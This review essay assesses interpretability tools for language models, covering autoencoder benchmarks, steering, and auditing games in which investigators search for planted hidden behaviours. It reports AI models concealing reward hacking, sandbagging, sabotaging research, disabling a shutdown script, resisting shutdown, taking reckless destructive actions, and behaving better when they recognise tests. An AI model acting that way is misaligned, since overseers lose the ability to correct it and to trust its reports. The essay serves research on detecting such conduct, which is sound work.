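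Longer training could spread a concept over more features and make it harder to remove. To find out whether it did, Chanin used a synthetic model, so that he could measure the autoencoders' true quality. The model had 16,384 features, some arranged in hierarchies like "mammal" and "pig", and he generated artificial activations by adding a few features together at a time. He then trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, without giving them the true features, and measured how closely each one's features matched the true ones.

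A good test should rank the autoencoders roughly in order of their true quality. Sparse probing with 16 features had a rank correlation with true quality of between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. For targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting, the correlation was −0.03. For spurious correlation removal, it was 0.65 when the test removed ten features. When the test removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with ten features removed, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin built from the true features.

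This is strong evidence against using either test to rank autoencoders, and Chanin recommends avoiding both. However, the synthetic activations are sums of a few separate features, which is the structure autoencoders are designed to find, and activations in real language models may not have this structure. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL with synthetic activations because both need real language.

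In another check, he scrambled a working autoencoder's decoder so that its features no longer corresponded to the right directions in the model's activations. Scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation hardly changed, because those tests don't use the decoder. Scores for RAVEL and the two rejected tests collapsed. So the rejected tests can detect severe damage that more reliable tests miss, even though they can't rank working autoencoders.

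Designers usually need to compare nearly identical autoencoders. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, three times each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the setting rather than from chance differences between training runs or fluctuations during training. Only seven of 34 scores could confidently separate the variants. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, two came from the 113-dataset version of sparse probing and one came from RAVEL. On nine scores, a different variant won in each of the three repeats, although random rankings would produce three different winners 38 per cent of the time.

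The old proxy metric is therefore among the most reliable measures available, which helps explain why researchers kept using it. But a metric can give consistent results without measuring what it is meant to measure.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic experiment in which autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. According to Chanin, the paper also reports that baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretation, sparse probing and editing a model's behaviour. Chanin's own randomised autoencoder did clearly worse than a trained one on every test, so the match with random baselines may depend on what a researcher randomises.

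### Do autoencoders beat simpler methods?

A ranking of autoencoders can't show whether even the best one is worth using. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods do better than autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks. Three other groups focused on comparing autoencoders with simpler methods.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on autoencoder features with classifiers trained directly on a language model's activations. They chose conditions in which they thought a few meaningful features might help, such as scarce data, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some datasets, but ordinary logistic regression did better on average in each condition. Adding autoencoders to a set of other methods and choosing among them also brought no consistent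 gain.

Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how easily they could have reached the opposite conclusion. Promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. For example, autoencoders seemed good at revealing spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

In their 2025 post on negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a more practical use, detecting when a user is asking a model for help with something harmful. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different sources. Many of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get past a model's safeguards, and the test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some examples only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request followed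 by an instruction to just count its words.

The simple alternative was a linear probe on all the activations at one layer. It was nearly perfect even on new data, although Smith and colleagues had expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training data and to handle new jailbreaks less well than a classifier based on a few autoencoder features. Classifiers with five or more autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new data, and those with a single feature did worse still. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations helped, but the classifiers still did worse than the probe.

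The autoencoders were useful in one way, revealing differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as texts that ended in brackets. The researchers then removed these differences, which may have made the linear probe look better, since it could otherwise have relied on them. But the researchers thought they would probably have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

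Partly because of these results, the team gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was not a fair test of autoencoders. Even one that split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce a better classifier than a linear probe, which is trained specifically to classify. He thought interpretability was more promising where people lack the labelled data to train a probe. One example is stopping a classifier of professions from relying on gender when every professor in the data is a man.

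The team replied that it had based its decision on several failed applications, and that it should not be so hard to find uses for a useful tool. Marks's own example has also become less convincing because, as he acknowledged, deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too. The same task is part of SAEBench's test for removing spurious correlations, so a good score there would not show that the task requires an autoencoder.

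### Steering a model towards a topic

Researchers can also use a feature to change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models follow an instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a concept, such as baseball. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which one low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeating "baseball" so often that the poem becomes incoherent.

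Autoencoder features did worse than both asking for the concept in the prompt and using a steering vector made from a difference in average activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels partly explained the features' poor steering results. Steering with a feature labelled "baseball" will fail if the feature actually responds to sports statistics, even if the feature itself is good. They matched features to the topic tags that people put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all of them. On several sites, the features then scored about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of extra training that takes relatively little compute. Prompting still scored higher than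 the features.

The rebuttal shows that AxBench had partly measured the quality of the labels. The comparison with LoRA is less convincing, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts rather than the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Matching features to tags also requires labelled data, whereas autoencoders are attractive mainly because they can find concepts nobody has labelled.

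Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to beat when a model has been trained to follow instructions. For someone who only wants a poem about baseball, a prompt is still the better choice. Steering is easier to justify as a way to check a feature's label, because a feature that makes the model write about baseball probably has something to do with baseball.

### The case for working on stand-in tasks

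In December 2025, the DeepMind team drew on its experience with autoencoders to give general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends that researchers measure progress on stand-in tasks, which it calls proxy tasks, and start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. Researchers should develop a complex method only if the simple ones fail.

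The post's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it while the model was running, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoder features did no better than the simple vector, which the DeepMind team considers significant given how much work had gone into autoencoders. The team also says that such a vector could itself contain something that makes a model misbehave, though it doubts that this happened here.

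Another example required no access to the model's internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied. This test took little effort and was convincing for Gemini, but the team notes that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

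*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, objects that stand-in tasks can drift away from the real goal. The team, which had already pointed out this danger, recommends that researchers keep looking for ways a task could mislead them and replace it when it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers noticing the drift, which is hard when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

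In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh rejects the compromise and wants researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. But the two goals are sometimes compatible. The DeepMind team would accept a prediction as a task, where a researcher who thinks she understands a mechanism states what will happen if she changes it, then checks. Passing such a test is better evidence of understanding than a low reconstruction error.

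The other major objection is that it is hard to predict when or how basic research will become useful. Newton could hardly have said which practical problem his mechanics would solve, and having to answer within weeks might have stopped him. The team accepts that a few undirected projects may produce the most important discoveries, and that some researchers should pursue them. But it believes interpretability researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a more practical one.

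It also lets researchers explore freely for a limited period, often about two weeks, before they look for a task that confirms what they have found. They may continue without one, but should decide to do so deliberately. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 work, uses objective tasks mostly for this final check and finds them less helpful earlier in the project. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually good at exploration and doubts that most researchers could safely copy its approach.

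Neither side can show how much faster the field would progress under its approach. The history of autoencoders supports the narrower claim that researchers should test a tool against simple alternatives early. A few comparisons on practical tasks changed the DeepMind team's plans more than all its earlier work on reconstruction did. But that is not a good reason to abandon every project that researchers can't yet test this way.

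### Which of these tests are application-grounded?

Very few of them are, because most have no users at all.

| Test | Closest description |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction, absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, targeted probe perturbation | Functionally grounded |
| Automated interpretation | Human-grounded, with language models in place of people |
| Spurious correlation removal, AxBench | Software does a simplified version of a useful task |
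| Detecting harmful requests | Software does part of a real task |
| Testing Sonnet 4.5 before release | Intended users do their real task |

Detecting harmful requests is arguably the most realistic of the benchmarks. A company could use such a classifier to monitor its models, and the new jailbreaks imitate a difficulty it would face. But the data came mostly from existing collections rather than from real users, and nobody had to read an explanation. As Orgad and colleagues argue, a method can be valuable even if nobody reads its output, so the benchmark is a realistic test of a tool, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the model better.

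The Sonnet 4.5 work meets the definition more fully, since researchers used the vector on the model they had to assess. However, the DeepMind team classes it as using a model's internals without interpreting them, because the researchers used the vector mainly to control the model. It was also a single case, and nobody knew the model's true rate of misbehaviour. To measure how much a tool helps people or software find a model's faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know, such as those in AuditBench.

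## Finding hidden behaviours as a test of interpretability tools

Researchers can create such models through an auditing game. One group trains a model to have an unwanted behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the investigators' conclusions. If some investigators have an interpretability tool and others don't, the difference in their success rates measures how much the tool helps.

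### Games with human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its developers don't intend. They then ran a game in which teams of people tried to discover the objective. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

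Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to measure how much any tool helps. Three out of four is consistent with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. If a tool raised the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 94 teams with the tool and 94 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, using the same formula as for the fraud experiment.

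Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to find enough expert human auditors for meaningful statistics. The available auditors also differ in skill, and they can't repeat an auditing game because they know the hidden behaviour after playing it once.

The company therefore built an investigator agent, a language model that uses tools to examine another model and report what it finds. In the game from Marks and colleagues, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. Agents often fixated on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic describes interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data as key to winning. But its researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so the results may not apply to other models. The agent is also an imperfect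 substitute for a human auditor, because it sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't.

### The 56 models in AuditBench

A single target can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others have to be triggered, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

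Each behaviour has four models, which differ in how they learned it and how well they hide it. Two learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other two learned from 40,000 invented documents, such as reports of fictional tests, that described the behaviour. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker form of this training used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stronger form also used examples of confessions, which the models were trained not to imitate.

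The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool:

- Four tools offered other ways of getting text from the target, or provided results from an automated tester.
- Five tools read or changed the target's internals. They included a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering vector and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
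- Three tools automated the sampling, with a second language model writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

After a fixed amount of work, the agent submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each model and configuration had 16 runs, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The researchers then found a fault in the data for the stronger concealment training, which had taught some models to write the user's next message as well as their own. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. Human teams could not have repeated the investigations, because they would already have learned the answers.

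### Which tools helped

| What the agent could use besides chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Three sampling tools it operated itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |
| Automated versions of the three sampling tools | 51.6–58.0% |

The sampling tools made no difference when the agent had to operate them itself, but their automated versions were the three best tools in the experiment. The best of these has the target continue many pieces of text. Unsurprisingly, it succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two types of model trained on documents, since these models learned their behaviour from similar text. Its overall score of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations.

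The success of the tools that use internals also depended heavily on how the target had been trained. The table shows the average change in success for all five of these tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Weaker concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Almost none (about 34% in both cases) | −3.8 points |

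The gains and losses nearly cancel out, so on average these five tools had no added benefit across the 56 models. This is partly due to the honesty vector. The other four tools average about 39 per cent, slightly better than chat. The gain of 6.7 points is also uncertain, because the figure for chat alone on those models comes from only 224 runs and has a margin of error of up to six points.

These results may explain why interpretability tools looked more important in Anthropic's earlier work. That game had a single target, and Sheshadri and colleagues based their document training on the method Marks and colleagues had used. The internals tools clearly did better than chat only when document training was combined with weaker concealment.

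A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *AuditBench* found the result discouraging for another reason. The researchers had trained the target models to withstand questioning but not inspection of their internals, which should have given tools that inspect internals an advantage. Another commenter replied that the result is mainly evidence against current tools, since researchers have tried only a small fraction of the approaches that might be possible.

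### A success for a sparse autoencoder

Results for individual targets can be much better than the average. One target, trained on documents with weaker concealment, expressed scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

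The researchers picked this comparison as an illustration from the 672 possible with 12 tools and 56 models. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance in a single planned comparison, but it is more likely to turn up somewhere among 672. The target was also one of 12 they had used to tune their tools, including the autoencoder's filter for irrelevant features.

The autoencoder also wasn't the best tool for this target. The activation oracle succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the automated sampling tools, which don't need access to internals, succeeded in 15. The case is good evidence that an autoencoder can point an investigator in the right direction, but not that an investigator would need one. Autoencoders provided little overall benefit on any of the four types of target.

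### Why useful evidence may not help the investigator

Full investigations take a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools with standalone tests that take fewer. In one, a language model saw a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour without investigating further. In another, a language model that already knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it.

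Tools that produced good evidence in these tests often did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

**The agent doesn't use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it. The agent with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs on behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed in targets trained on documents. It also often used the sampling tools badly, for example by having the target begin a reply with words the target would probably have written anyway.

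**The tool distracts the agent.** The automated tester mostly looked for dramatic behaviour such as sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. This helped agents find some behaviours and made them miss others more often. With the summaries, they found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but they found a concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. The honesty vector was worse, because it often made targets admit to faults they didn't have.

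**The agent doesn't draw the right conclusion.** One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features are a strong clue to someone who already knows the answer, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

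The gap resembles the difference between a proxy metric and a test with users. A judge who knows the answer only has to recognise a clue, while an investigator has to notice it among many irrelevant details and work out what it means. In Speith and Langer's terms, the tool provided information but the agent did not turn it into understanding.

Some of this gap is due to the agent. A more capable model might use the tools more often and interpret the clues better, which could change the ranking of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that automation may then matter less. But a more capable model might also find more behaviours through chat alone, leaving less for any tool to add.

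### How realistic is the game?

The task is closer to real work than most tests of interpretability tools, and since companies now use agents to audit models, an agent may be one of the intended users of these tools. The target models are less realistic, because the researchers gave each one its behaviour through brief training on that behaviour alone. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be more spread out and harder to find.

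The scoring also doesn't penalise false accusations. An agent that makes nine false accusations and one correct one gets full marks, but a developer who received that list would have to investigate all ten. Every target in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an agent would accuse a harmless model. A tool could also raise the score by encouraging more varied guesses, without making the agent better at deciding which one was right.

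### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that arose without any such training. They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations and had an investigator agent look for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused it.

In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model.

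Experiments like this provide a known answer without a planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points, then asked it how likely the claim was to be true. Sometimes Opus could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. All three kinds of tool had been useful in earlier auditing games.

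None of the tools helped. The researchers scored how reliably Opus rated true claims above false ones on 1,294 claims about Gemma, using a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Access to a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no benefit with a second target model, or when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

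Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier for these tools to find because the behaviours add something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, a tool may show that the word is active even though nobody has mentioned it. In the programming example, the cause was already visible in the prompt. Opus needed evidence of whether the parameter names had caused the mistake, which the tools hardly ever provided. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

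They also questioned whether tools are needed to suggest explanations. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour, such as answering an English question in Russian. They then gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and had them list five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three suggestions in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

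This can be reconciled with AuditBench, where the agent struggled to think of the right hypothesis, because the tasks were different. The AuditBench agent had to find out what was wrong with a model, while the Claude models already had a description of the behaviour and only had to explain it. Tools may still be useful for finding a problem even if they add little to explaining it.

The test has limits too. It excluded steering and other changes to a model's internals, because these would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also simpler than those that worry safety researchers. Anyone with access to the model could have tested the edits directly, whereas interpretability tools would be most valuable where no such check exists.

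### Audits before release

Developers already use the tools in those harder cases. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes what the company believes is the first pre-release audit of a leading model to examine its internals. In that audit, researchers used a steering vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and the model misbehaved more often.

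Researchers began the investigation by comparing an early version of the model with the final one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, and several of these concerned fake or fictional content. This suggested that the model had become more sensitive to signs that a scenario was artificial. However, the model also mentioned being tested more and more often in its written answers as training went on, so researchers could have reached the same suspicion by reading transcripts.

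By using steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, researchers could estimate how it would behave if it took the scenarios to be real. This would have been harder to do from transcripts. In one set of 100 scenarios, the model mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time. Discarding those answers would have left fewer than 20, and the model might have recognised some of the remaining scenarios as tests without mentioning it.

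Anthropic also suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. None of these caused misaligned actions, so the effect was probably not just a result of disturbing the model. However, it varied between tests, with misaligned actions rising to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research and staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning.

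This is the strongest case for an incremental benefit in a real audit, but the experiment didn't measure that benefit. The comparison with random features tested whether the choice of vector mattered. To measure the benefit, Anthropic would have needed a second team to assess the model without the tools, perhaps by writing more realistic scenarios, and a way to tell which team's estimate was closer to the truth.

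Later audits have used interpretability to support claims about what a model recognises while it acts. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This could matter to developers because a model that doesn't recognise a boundary may need different training from one that recognises it and crosses it anyway. But finding a representation of wrongdoing doesn't show what role it played in the action.

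Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in a blog post on their experiment that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools with reading the transcript. As a result, readers generally can't tell how much evidence the tools added. They still consider the tools valuable, partly because a second source can make a conclusion more credible, but they advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

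Researchers could measure the benefit of interpretability tools by testing the audit that uses them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a lighter version of Anthropic's audit was run on five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher who normally works on these audits reviewed the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated reports and average scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts.

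Unlike AuditBench, this game included harmless models, so it could have revealed false accusations. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and one wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning. The auditor got a perfect result by reading transcripts, so an interpretability tool could not have improved it. A test of such a tool would need saboteurs that hide better, with some auditors using the tool and others working only from the transcripts.
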